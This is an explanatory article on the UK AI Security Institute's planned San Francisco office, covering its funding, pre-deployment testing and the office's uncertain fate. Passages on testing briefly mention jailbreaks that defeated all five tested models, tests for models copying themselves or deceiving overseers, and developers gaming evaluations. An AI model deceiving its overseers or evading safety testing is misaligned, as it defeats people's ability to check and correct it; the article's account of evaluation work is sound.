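# The UK AI Security Institute's San Francisco office

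## What the institute does and why it needs the developers' consent

The San Francisco office of the UK AI Security Institute was to be the first overseas branch of a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers to the public. Ministers announced it in May 2024 and expected it to open that summer, close to the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the office ever opened. Several websites describe it as a working office, but no official confirmation has come to light. In November 2026 the institute was offering recruits a desk in London or one of six other British cities, and did not mention California.

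### Origins and remit

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. That November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and called it the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. The research team moved to the new institute, while the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT's policy officials.

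In October 2026, the institute's own website still listed it as a directorate of DSIT, which would make it a unit inside a ministry. But Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, a legal commentary from the same month, describes DSIT as a former department.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the institute's founding paper, gave it the job of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Under the same paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

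In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed what it would test for. Under misuse, it tests whether a model makes it easier to carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon. Under autonomy, it tests whether a model can act for long stretches without supervision, copy itself across the internet or deceive the people overseeing it. Under safeguards, it tests how hard it is to break the protections that developers put on their models. It also tests for effects on society such as manipulation and bias.

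The methods range from easy to very laborious. The easiest is a fixed set of questions with automatic marking. The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Agent tests give the model software tools and a goal, often to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system it must hack into. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies, the slowest method, compare how well people do a task with the model against how well they do it with existing tools such as a search engine.

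The institute's American counterpart was founded as the US AI Safety Institute under the Department of Commerce and later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, which normally has no legal force, committing the two bodies to work together on testing, standards and research. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American body's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, though it calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

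### Staff and money

When ministers announced the San Francisco plan, the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, up from two dozen staff researchers in February 2024. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff.

The institute's budget is hard to state because the published figures measure different things. The £100 million of 2023 was initial funding. DSIT then promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it was still needed, but did not say what that level was. The figure of about £50 million a year cited for the early period is probably the £100 million divided over two financial years.

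The AI Security Institute gives its current funding as £66 million per financial year. The £240 million is a total for several years. It comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for years ahead, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* coverage lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. Mint reports that the institute got the £240 million "in 2025", which a reader could mistake for one year's spending. Spread over four years, it comes to £60 million a year, and over three years, £80 million, which is roughly consistent with the £66 million.

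The £360 million figure comes from a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, which gives it as the amount of government money behind the institute, without a breakdown. It is probably a running total since 2023, because the first £100 million and the £240 million already come to £340 million, but that is a guess. It can't include the extra £120 million that the government gave the institute in October 2026, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, because the article came out five months before that award. It is a coincidence that £240 million plus £120 million is also £360 million. The £120 million is additional to the £360 million, and CNA doesn't say what period it covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure.

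### How a pre-deployment test runs

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes in some detail both how this is done and how the institute would like it to be done.

The institute does much of its work before it gets access to a model. Staff choose systems they expect to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. They write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, and senior researchers and outside advisers review them. The institute likens this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see the data. It prepares early mostly because there may be little time between getting access and the model's launch.

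Once the developer grants access, the institute's testers reach the model remotely through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program send requests to another. They need more access than an ordinary customer gets. The institute wants to test both the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to train the model further itself. Testing only the public version could miss dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to, and someone who gets past the refusal would then get the answer.

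The testers need access to the model from the company, and they also want regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the employees who know the model best. Those employees can explain what it is good at, how to prompt it to bring out its abilities, what safeguards the company plans and what the company's own tests found.

The institute has been piloting three tiers of testing. The first uses light automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers move to a standard tier with hand-made attacks and some expert red teaming, which takes another week or two. A large jump in ability triggers the most thorough tier, with full red teaming and perhaps a human uplift study, and this can take several weeks. Testers compare the scores with those of people or earlier models, then report to the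 developer before release.

Developers have no duty to act on the institute's findings, but Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, told The New York Times that they try to fix the problems his team finds and report back.

Both sides have secrets to protect during testing. The institute gives each company and each test a code name, and restricts information to named lists of staff. It also asks for guarantees that the developer will not log the test questions, and it keeps some of its methodology from the companies. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, deliberately or not.

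### Access by agreement

No British statute compels a developer to share a model with the institute. Companies grant access by voluntary agreement and can withdraw it. This arrangement began with commitments the government obtained before the Bletchley summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* records that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the UK institute access to their latest models before release. According to the UK institute's founding paper, its research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the government would "seek" from the companies.

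A company can also agree to testing but allow little access. It can offer a few days when the testers need weeks, or provide the public version of a model without the helpful-only one. Even companies that cooperate do not tell the institute's researchers how the leading models are trained, according to the New York Times article.

A company that agrees to testing gets help from experts who can draw on intelligence about weapons and hostile groups that no private firm holds. An outside examination also carries more weight with the public than the company's word about its own product. But testing takes staff time, information could leak, and the testers might find something awkward shortly before launch. How a company weighs these benefits and risks will depend a good deal on whether it trusts the testers. Personal contact, and therefore the institute's location, might affect that trust.

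A company's consent is sometimes not enough. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the institute's access lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked American developers to hold back new models. It concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and that only legislation would give it a right to access models.

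Many in Parliament want such legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British law. The committee would give the enforcement powers to a new regulator and leave the institute to supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The main difficulty, which the committee concedes, is that most of the leading models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China. It describes these firms as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach.

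A law could still attach conditions to doing business in Britain, and a bill before Parliament in late 2026 may partly do so. Commentators disagree about how far its AI clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies wherever they are and test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information once an AI agent has escaped control and caused an incident. Smith also gives a reason for caution about compulsion in general. She cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and she blames regulatory friction. Britain has no leading general-purpose developer of its own, so it could lose access to models if companies decide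 that operating there is not worth the trouble.

For now, ministers still ask for developers' cooperation rather than require it. The institute has millions in funding, according to Civil Service World, but this gives it no right of access to the companies. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned Parliament about the pace of AI on 30 November 2026, the 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* asked the companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

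### What distance changes

Distance hardly matters for the testing itself. The model stays on the developer's servers and testers reach it over a network, so a researcher in London can run the same tests as one across the street from the company. Scheduled technical meetings work over video.

Other dealings suffer more from distance. An engineer may mention over lunch that a launch has moved or that a model did something strange in training, but would never call a meeting to say so. Recruitment is harder too, since plenty of people with the right experience live around San Francisco and do not want to move their families to London. And if a company will not let some sensitive material leave its building, somebody has to go there to see it. These points are inferred from how the work runs, and they do not show how much extra access a nearby office would provide.

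However, the institute also has a reason to hire in Britain. A government tester's special advantage is secret knowledge, and clearance to handle it usually depends on having lived in the UK. The institute tells applicants that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually ten. Not every post needs vetting, but an American hired in San Francisco would ordinarily have had no quick way into the classified work.

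In May 2024, two of the four companies that had promised the institute access, OpenAI and Anthropic, had their headquarters in San Francisco. Google's was in Mountain View, some 35 miles to the south, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had its head office in London. Microsoft's was in Redmond, near Seattle, in the same time zone as California. OpenAI had also chosen London in 2023 for its first office outside the United States, Anthropic had staff there, and Microsoft had just announced an AI laboratory in the city. But most of the senior people who decided what to release, and when, were in California or Washington state.

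San Francisco is normally eight hours behind London, so two teams that both work from nine to five share no working time. The gap is seven hours for two or three weeks in March and one week in the autumn, because the two countries change their clocks on different dates. If a tester in London reports at 10 a.m. that the model has stopped responding properly, the developer's engineer reads the message at 9 a.m. San Francisco time, which is 5 p.m. in London. The tester is about to go home by then and acts on the answer the next morning. At that rate, a light test of one to two weeks allows five to ten exchanges. If the tester stays until 7 p.m., the tester and engineer have two hours to work together, and people presumably do that in busy weeks.

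An office in San Francisco would have removed this delay between tester and developer, but it would have put the same eight-hour time difference between the institute's staff in California and the colleagues in London who wrote the tests and had to approve the report.

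## May 2024: the plan and the reasons given for it

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, announced the San Francisco office on Monday 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted with South Korea. The office would open that summer, with a first team of technical staff under a research director. It would be a "complementary branch" of the London headquarters, where the institute had its roughly 30 technical staff and planned to keep hiring. These details come from the government's press release, which SystemTek's *UK Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024) reprinted. The release gave no headcount, budget or address for the new office. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that there was no information on which roles the institute would hire for, or how many.

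It is also unclear how the California staff's work would have differed from that of the London staff. According to the release, London would keep growing and acquire the expertise to assess frontier systems, which suggests the main testing work would stay there. The institute already had three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, so the San Francisco director would presumably have been a fourth.

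The schedule left only three or four months to find a director, hire a team and rent an office. In his progress report of the same day, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that jobs in London were open and that San Francisco jobs would follow soon.

The office was one of several announcements that day. The institute also published results from its tests of five models. Several solved simple hacking challenges, and several answered chemistry and biology questions at about PhD level. None could finish long tasks without human help. Basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, worked on all of them. The institute didn't name the models, but they were all publicly available, so it probably needed little special access to test them.

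### Differences between the official accounts

The government gave its reasons for the office in three places, and they differ. The press release listed the talent in the Bay Area, engagement with the largest AI labs, and closer relations with the United States. *Announcing our San Francisco office*, a two-sentence notice on AISI's website, listed the talent, the American partner and the wider AI research community, but not the labs. Hogarth's report mentioned only talent and the Americans.

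The press focused on the companies. Landi (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, wrote in The Independent that the purpose was to get closer to the tech giants of Silicon Valley, and Computer Weekly named OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's notice does not mention the companies, but the omission does not tell us much because the notice is written like the introduction to a job advertisement. Still, the institute tests these companies' products, which gives it some reason not to publicise a wish to be near them.

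Donelan also wanted to raise Britain's standing in AI, though she did not list this purpose with the others. She called the expansion "British leadership in AI in action" and tied it to her plan to set international standards, which she was about to discuss in Seoul. Newsio's *Britain expands AI safety institute to San Francisco amid scrutiny* (2024) described the office as partly a bid to improve Britain's image as a leading country on AI risk. An announcement could serve this purpose even if no office opened, whereas the other purposes all required staff there.

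### Hiring in the Bay Area

Starting with a research director made sense for attracting people who would not move to London, because researchers often choose a job by who leads the team.

The plan assumes that for enough of these people the obstacle was London, rather than the salary or working for a foreign government. Hogarth wrote that in less than a year, and without an overseas office, the institute had recruited from across the world and built one of the largest safety evaluation teams anywhere, so London was not putting everyone off. But the institute's record doesn't settle whether London was the obstacle for others, because the people who joined had accepted the location, salary and employer, and Hogarth gave no figures for those who had turned the job down.

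This purpose also conflicted with the American partnership, because the US institute wanted to hire the same people. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in a public interview that July, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), that she was recruiting top researchers from MIT and Stanford. Her head of safety, Paul Christiano, had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Kelly also said that the number of "patriots in this field" was inspiring. An American who gives up a high salary out of patriotism will probably not do so for the British government. Britain could still have appealed to people who cared more about the work than about which country they served, and it had a larger team for them to join, but anyone it hired might otherwise have joined the US institute.

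To judge whether this part of the plan had worked, the institute could have asked the people it hired whether they would have refused the same job in London. Filling the office would not have shown this. The recruits' backgrounds would also matter, because a few people who had recently built or tested models at OpenAI or Anthropic would have brought knowledge that was hard to find in Britain, whereas the institute could have hired recent graduates at home.

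### Getting closer to the developers

The release referred to engaging with labs that have headquarters "in both London and San Francisco". The institute was already close to the London labs, so the argument for a Californian office rests on the others, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. Regular contact with their engineers might have settled small disputes over access before they led to refusals. This would help only if distance, or the unfamiliarity that comes with it, was part of why the companies weren't sharing their models.

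There was some evidence that distance from London mattered. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release, according to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so.

But this comparison covers only four companies, and Google DeepMind differs from the others in ways besides location. It employs many people in Britain and has its own reasons to stay on good terms with British ministers. The American companies may have held back because of short launch schedules or worries about leaks, and a nearby office would not remove either problem. The report may also have been incomplete, since Hogarth wrote in May that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading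 companies, though he did not name the model or the companies.

A fair test of the office would have compared access before and after it opened: how many days testers had, how long before launch they had them, and whether they could use the helpful-only version. If proximity was the cause, access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should have improved more than access to Google DeepMind's, because the office did not bring the institute closer to Google DeepMind. If access to all three companies' models had improved equally, a shared cause would be more likely, such as pressure from ministers or the institute's growing reputation.

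### The American partner and the April memorandum

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, had signed the memorandum of understanding between the two institutes on 1 April 2024, seven weeks before the office announcement. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary of the memorandum, gives both institutes the same list of tasks:

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and infrastructure
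- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- do technical research together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allow

The two sides also planned to seek similar arrangements with other countries and to work with them on international standards.

Almost all of this is worded as something the institutes "intend" to do. Only the joint test has a number attached, and the two sides chose a kind of model they could test without early access from a developer. The summary gives no budget or deadline for the joint work and does not mention an office.

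The reference to contracts could matter a good deal in practice. A developer that lets British testers see an unreleased model can presumably require them by contract to keep their findings confidential. The testers then could not tell their American colleagues, even if both worked in the same building.

The partnership was supposed to start at once. Donelan told the UK Parliament in a written statement on 16 April that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (*UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). When an interviewer asked Kelly in July how the memorandum was going, she answered "so far so good". No British office had opened in San Francisco by then, so the two bodies could evidently work together without one, though it is unclear how much an office would have added.

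San Francisco at first seems an odd place to meet the Americans. The US institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has its headquarters in Maryland, just outside Washington. Kelly also said that her institute's strength was bringing together expertise from the defence and intelligence agencies and the departments for homeland security, health and energy. Most of the people who run these bodies are in or near Washington too. British officials who wanted to meet them would do better to go to Washington, where Britain already has an embassy.

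However, the US institute also had staff in California. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a NIST slide deck from 11 June 2024, includes a presentation in which Kelly described her team as "housed in San Francisco and Washington, DC offices". She also planned an international meeting on AI safety in San Francisco that autumn. If her technical staff were mainly in California, San Francisco was a good place for British testers to work with them, but she didn't say how the staff were divided between the two offices.

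San Francisco also shares more working hours with Washington than London does. Washington is normally five hours behind London and three ahead of San Francisco. If everyone works from nine to five, a tester in San Francisco shares five hours a day with Washington, while one in London shares three. An office in Washington would have shared all eight.

Britain and the US could also have got much of the same benefit more cheaply by lending each other staff, which the memorandum already provided for exploring. On the day Donelan announced the San Francisco office, she also announced an agreement with Canada that would enable secondments between the two countries' institutes without a British office in Canada. A British tester working inside the US institute would probably have learned more about how the Americans work than one in a separate office. The partnership is therefore a weak reason for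 opening an office, though it would have been a useful extra if Britain was going to open one anyway to hire people.

The memorandum already provided for one joint test, so a single test would not have shown that the office worked. Regular tests of unreleased models by mixed teams, or American use of British test software that the two sides had adapted together, would have been better evidence.

### Reaching other researchers

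The institute said least about the wider research community, which it mentioned only in its own notice. The Bay Area has two leading universities for computer science, Stanford and Berkeley, and several non-profits that study AI risk. Staff living there could attend seminars, find co-authors, and hear about new ways of testing models months before publication.

Much of this exchange happens online, though, and the institute was already taking part. It had just released Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use free of charge. Hogarth wrote that open-source software could help coordinate work across borders and institutions. A researcher in Berkeley can download Inspect, or contribute improvements, without meeting anyone from the institute. An office would have had to produce something beyond that, such as joint papers with Bay Area researchers, or tests that grew out of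 conversations there and became part of the institute's regular work. The institute could have counted these, but it would have been hard to know which ones a few long visits from London would also have produced.

### Criticism of testing by consent

On 17 May, three days before the San Francisco office was announced, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a post arguing that the AI Safety Institute's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. The post came too early to discuss the office, but its criticism applies to the arrangement that the office was supposed to improve.

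The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and concluded that a company can game the tests, for instance by choosing which ones to use. A small change to a model after testing can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so the AI Safety Institute might test one version while the public gets another. Even an accurate test of a model is weak evidence about the safety of a product built on it, because that depends on who uses the product and what for.

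The post also argues that testing depended on the companies' consent. Testers usually could not examine a model's training data, which makes it hard to know what dangerous abilities to look for. Many evaluators said that current practice suited companies better than the public, because companies prefer to test for performance and for problems that would embarrass them. Above all, the institute could not stop a release or attach conditions to it. The post compares this to letting a drug company alone set the standards for testing its medicines, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval.

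The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and other regulators powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that appear too unsafe. Companies would have to comply to operate in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators on how AI products behave in use. It warned that effective safety regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry might have to pay for some of it.

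An office in San Francisco would have helped with only a small part of this. Staff who knew a company's engineers might have heard sooner that the model had changed after the test, and might have persuaded the company to show them more, but they could not have stopped a release. Closer contact might even have made one problem worse by leading the testers to share the companies' view of which risks deserve attention.

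The post overstates its case when it claims that testing is "only meaningful" with a legal power to approve products before sale. A company may fix a weak safeguard because testers found it, and ministers can prepare for a risk they have no power to ban. The institute said it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in real use, Computer Weekly reported, so the two sides agreed on a fair amount about what the tests could show. But the post is right that none of this helps when a company refuses to take part.

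### The argument about legislation

Newsio's report on the office mentioned that Britain was facing criticism for having no formal AI regulation while the European Union pressed ahead with its AI Act, which was still awaiting approval by the member states. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, by 2022 the government was already telling existing regulators to govern AI lightly at the point of use and avoiding direct regulation of the technology itself.

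Hogarth gave the government's answer in his progress report, writing that when a technology moves so fast, "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". Ministers had therefore published their early thinking in white papers instead of passing laws. The institute's job was to measure the risks so that policymakers would understand them.

This is a reasonable case for waiting. A law written in 2022 around the chatbots of the time might have fitted the models of 2024 badly. The disagreement was also partly about timing, since the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the government's position, which now accepted that legislation would eventually be needed. But the government wanted evidence before it legislated, and companies could withhold some of the best evidence because no law required them to share it. The San Francisco office might have eased this problem if personal contact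 had persuaded the companies to share more. Otherwise, ministers would have kept waiting for evidence they had no way to obtain.

A week later, on 28 May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the same problem in a report. It praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but, according to Research Professional News, expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models. Rishi Sunak had already called a general election for 4 July, so the committee addressed its advice to the next government. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the committee wanted that government to be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack the powers to protect the public.

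## July 2024 to today: the spending review, the delay and whether the office opened

Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, two days after Donelan announced the San Francisco office. By convention, British departments put off large new commitments during a campaign, so the institute could probably make little progress on leasing space or hiring a research director until the vote on 4 July. Labour won, and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan as Technology Secretary. The office was due to open that summer, about a third of which had already passed.

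### The cuts and the Reuters report

The new government said it had to fill a £22 billion hole in the public finances. It dropped £1.3 billion of technology spending that the Conservatives had planned, including £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The San Francisco office was not part of those cuts, but on 29 August Martin Coulter of Reuters reported that the government was considering scrapping it too.

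Coulter attributed this to one anonymous source "close to" DSIT, which could mean an official, a former adviser or an outsider who talks to officials. Three sources told him for the same article that Kyle had sacked Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the institute, from his job as a senior policy adviser, and that Kyle wanted to spread AI through public services and cut direct investment in industry. Rajkumar had announced his own departure without saying that anyone had ended his contract. It is unclear whether he had any part in the San Francisco plan.

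A government spokesperson told Reuters that ministers remained committed to using AI for growth and opportunity, but did not mention the office in the published reply. The omission is only weak evidence that the office was not about to open. Mentioning an imminent opening would have been an easy way to rebut the story, but press officers often answer several questions with one general statement, and Reuters may have printed only part of it.

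Eight days later, *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and said Labour would "no longer contribute significantly" to the San Francisco office. It names no source for this, and the wording is odd because Britain had no known partner to share the cost. The commentary also repeats the £1.3 billion, the Edinburgh supercomputer and Rajkumar's sacking, all of which were in the Reuters article, so its author probably turned "considering scrapping" into a decision ministers had already taken. It should not count as a second source for cancellation.

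### Cost and party politics as explanations

Dropping the office would have saved very little, although cost is the most obvious reason for doing so. If the office had employed, say, 20 people at $100,000 each, the bottom of the range Reuters gave, their pay would have been about £1.5 million a year, or just over a thousandth of the £1.3 billion. Rent and Californian salaries could have made the total several times higher, but it would still have been a small sum.

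Small projects do get cut, though, and this one was easy to cut because it had barely started. If the institute had not yet hired anyone or signed a lease, ministers could drop the office without making redundancies or paying a landlord a penalty. Someone who had attended a Downing Street meeting with venture capital firms told Coulter that Kyle saw AI as "an easy source of savings". That remark is consistent with this explanation, but it was an outsider's impression of the whole AI budget and not evidence about the office.

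Cost explains later events less well. The June 2025 Spending Review was generous to the institute, which Mint's *AI oversight* calls the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. If money had been the only obstacle, the institute could presumably have opened a small office then.

The Reuters source gave a different motive, saying that Labour needed to look different from the Conservatives and that "reining in the AI safety stuff" was an easy way to do it. This turned out to be a poor prediction of the institute's future. In October 2024 the junior minister Feryal Clark told an MP in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the government's planned AI legislation would put the institute on a statutory footing. A ministerial letter of January 2025, published by the UK Parliament, repeated that promise and committed the government to "supporting and growing" the institute.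 The legislation had not arrived by late 2026, but the institute did grow.

Kyle could still have had a party motive for dropping the office itself, though this is a guess. Donelan had presented it as part of her own plan for setting international standards, and a Labour minister had little to gain from finishing it. Kyle could support the institute and still prefer to spend its money in Britain. The only person known to have suggested a similar motive was anonymous and was talking about Labour's attitude to AI safety in general.

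### The delay and American politics

The Financial Times later reported that the American office was delayed, as the incoming Trump administration took a different line on AI regulation. This claim is weaker than the Reuters article's, because a government can delay an office it still means to open. If both reports were right, the plan survived the cuts of summer 2024 and then stalled, though they may describe the same indecision at two different times. No minister is known to have publicly confirmed either report.

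Donald Trump's policies cannot explain why the office missed its first opening date, in summer 2024, because he did not win the election until 5 November and took office on 20 January 2025. British officials might have wanted to see who won before committing, but there is no evidence that they did. The British election, the spending cuts and the very short timetable are enough to explain the first few months of delay.

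American politics better explains why nobody revived the plan in 2025. One purpose of the office was to work with the US institute, which the Biden administration had created. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). British officials could not be sure at that point that the US institute would keep its staff or still agree to joint tests. They may also have worried that the new administration would see a British office set up to examine American companies as foreign regulation, even though the UK institute is not a regulator.

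The change of administration undermined one argument for the office but left the others largely intact. The engineers and companies were still in the Bay Area, and a less reliable American government could even have given Britain more reason to build its own relations with OpenAI and Anthropic. The change could justify waiting a few months to see what happened to the US institute, but it doesn't explain why the British government said nothing more about the plan after that.

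### The change of name

On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (Kyle, 2025). In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, he explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025).

In a fuller written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the team concentrated on how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

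Kyle wrote that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. A year earlier, however, the institute's list of things to test for had included bias and other effects on society. So the government was narrowing the institute's public remit as well as renaming it, although the institute had worked on weapons and cyberattacks from the start.

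Journalists linked the new name to the Trump administration. Axios, which had heard about it from unnamed sources before the announcement, reported it alongside the administration's move away from safety as a main goal. Fortune (2025) wrote that the revised mission appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The timing makes this interpretation plausible, but Kyle himself cited national security and crime. He also still warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which is the kind of concern the Reuters source had expected Labour to rein in.

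Kyle did not mention San Francisco in his statement, and no evidence has emerged linking the name change to the office. There could be an indirect connection. The partners he named were all British public bodies, and some of them do classified work that recruits in California could not easily have joined. A team that worked mostly with these partners would have had less use for a branch abroad. But Kyle also described the institute's work as rooted in its partnerships with frontier AI companies, and praised American firms for taking security risks seriously. Working with those companies was still a reason to have staff near San Francisco.

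### Where the claim that it opened comes from

Several websites say that the office opened in 2024. At least two of these claims date from the week of the announcement, when the office did not yet exist. Fowle (2024) is headlined *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco*, but the article says that the office was "expected to open this summer". Anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the office was already open.

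The trade association techUK (2024) made the mistake in its text, telling its members on 21 May, one day after the announcement, that the institute had "opened a new office in San Francisco". It was summarising the institute's fourth progress report, in which the institute wrote only that it had "announced" the office. The rest of techUK's sentence, about hiring more top talent and collaborating closely with the Americans, follows the notice on the institute's website almost word for word. That notice began "We are opening an office", so techUK seems to have changed the tense.

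Later websites may have copied one of these pages or made the same mistake independently. A statement that the office "opened in 2024" is very weak evidence unless it includes a detail that was not in the May announcement, such as an address, an opening date or the name of the person in charge. No such detail has come to light.

### What the official record contains

The AI Security Institute's own list of organisational news includes no office opening for the summer of 2024. After the San Francisco announcement of 20 May, the next item is a call for conference submissions, dated 19 September. Two more items followed in October, one of them an essay by the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, on why he had joined and why other technical people should too. The institute was plainly trying to recruit, and a new office in California would have been worth advertising to the same readers.

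In March 2026 the original notice was still on AISI's website, written in the present tense. It still referred to the US AI Safety Institute, which had changed its name by then, so the page had probably just been forgotten. AISI had since added a note about its own new name to its May 2024 progress report, but it had added nothing to the San Francisco notice to say whether the office had opened or the plan was over.

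DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2025 covers the whole period in which the office should have opened. DSIT's *Performance report* (2025) describes the core department as having "regional offices across the UK", and its passages on the institute cover the change of name and the criminal misuse team but mention no American branch. This does not prove that the office never opened, because a report on a department of more than 3,000 people could easily omit an office with a handful of staff. It also refers to "overseas networks for information gathering" without saying where they are, so DSIT evidently did not list every place where it had people or contacts.

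The report does show that DSIT wanted more of its jobs outside London. By early 2025 a quarter of its posts were outside the capital, a target set for 2027, and it was still expanding around the country. The institute's later choice of locations fits that policy. In November 2026 its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offered an office in central London or a desk in a government building in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol. The only arrangement it mentioned for working abroad was occasional remote work.

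This page is weaker evidence than it looks. It listed no open technical jobs at the time, and its one vacancy was for a workplace technology engineer in London, so an American branch with no vacancies might not have appeared there. According to the page, benefits may also differ for people on secondment or consulting contracts, and a few people in California could have had such arrangements. The page was also partly out of date, since it still placed the institute within DSIT, while the government's main website listed it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

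That move makes it harder to say who would now be responsible for the plan. In September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The ministers who had promised the San Francisco office had left their posts long before, and their department apparently no longer existed. No parliamentary answer explaining what happened to the plan has come to light.

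### Delayed, cancelled or never opened

The government appears never to have announced that the office had opened. The office was certainly late, because the summer of 2024 passed without any sign of it, and the Financial Times also reported a delay. The claim that ministers considered scrapping it is credible but rests on one anonymous source. There is no good evidence that they formally cancelled it. The closest is AEI's commentary, which seems to be based on a misreading of the Reuters article.

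The office probably never opened at all, rather than opening without an announcement. It was meant to attract recruits and build relationships with companies, which it couldn't do if nobody knew it existed. It would have needed job advertisements and a head whom people in the field could name, and more than two years later there should be some public trace of it. A few of the institute's staff may have worked from California for a time, perhaps in a British consulate or a partner's building, but that would not be the office Donelan announced.

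The plan most likely lapsed. Because the office had no staff and no lease, ministers could end the plan by never approving the money, which spared them a headline about closing it. They could still revive it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute's way of working had been "under threat", and some in government may see that as a reason to try again. Any decision officials took in 2024 or 2025 should be in their advice to ministers, which someone could request under the Freedom of Information Act, along with any lease or American payroll records.

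## Staffing: the planned San Francisco team and hiring in London

The government did not say how many people would join the research director in San Francisco. Coulter wrote in his Reuters article that the staff would have earned market rates, estimated at more than $100,000 each. The institute's technical staff include research scientists, who design tests and analyse the results, and research engineers, who build the software that runs the tests.

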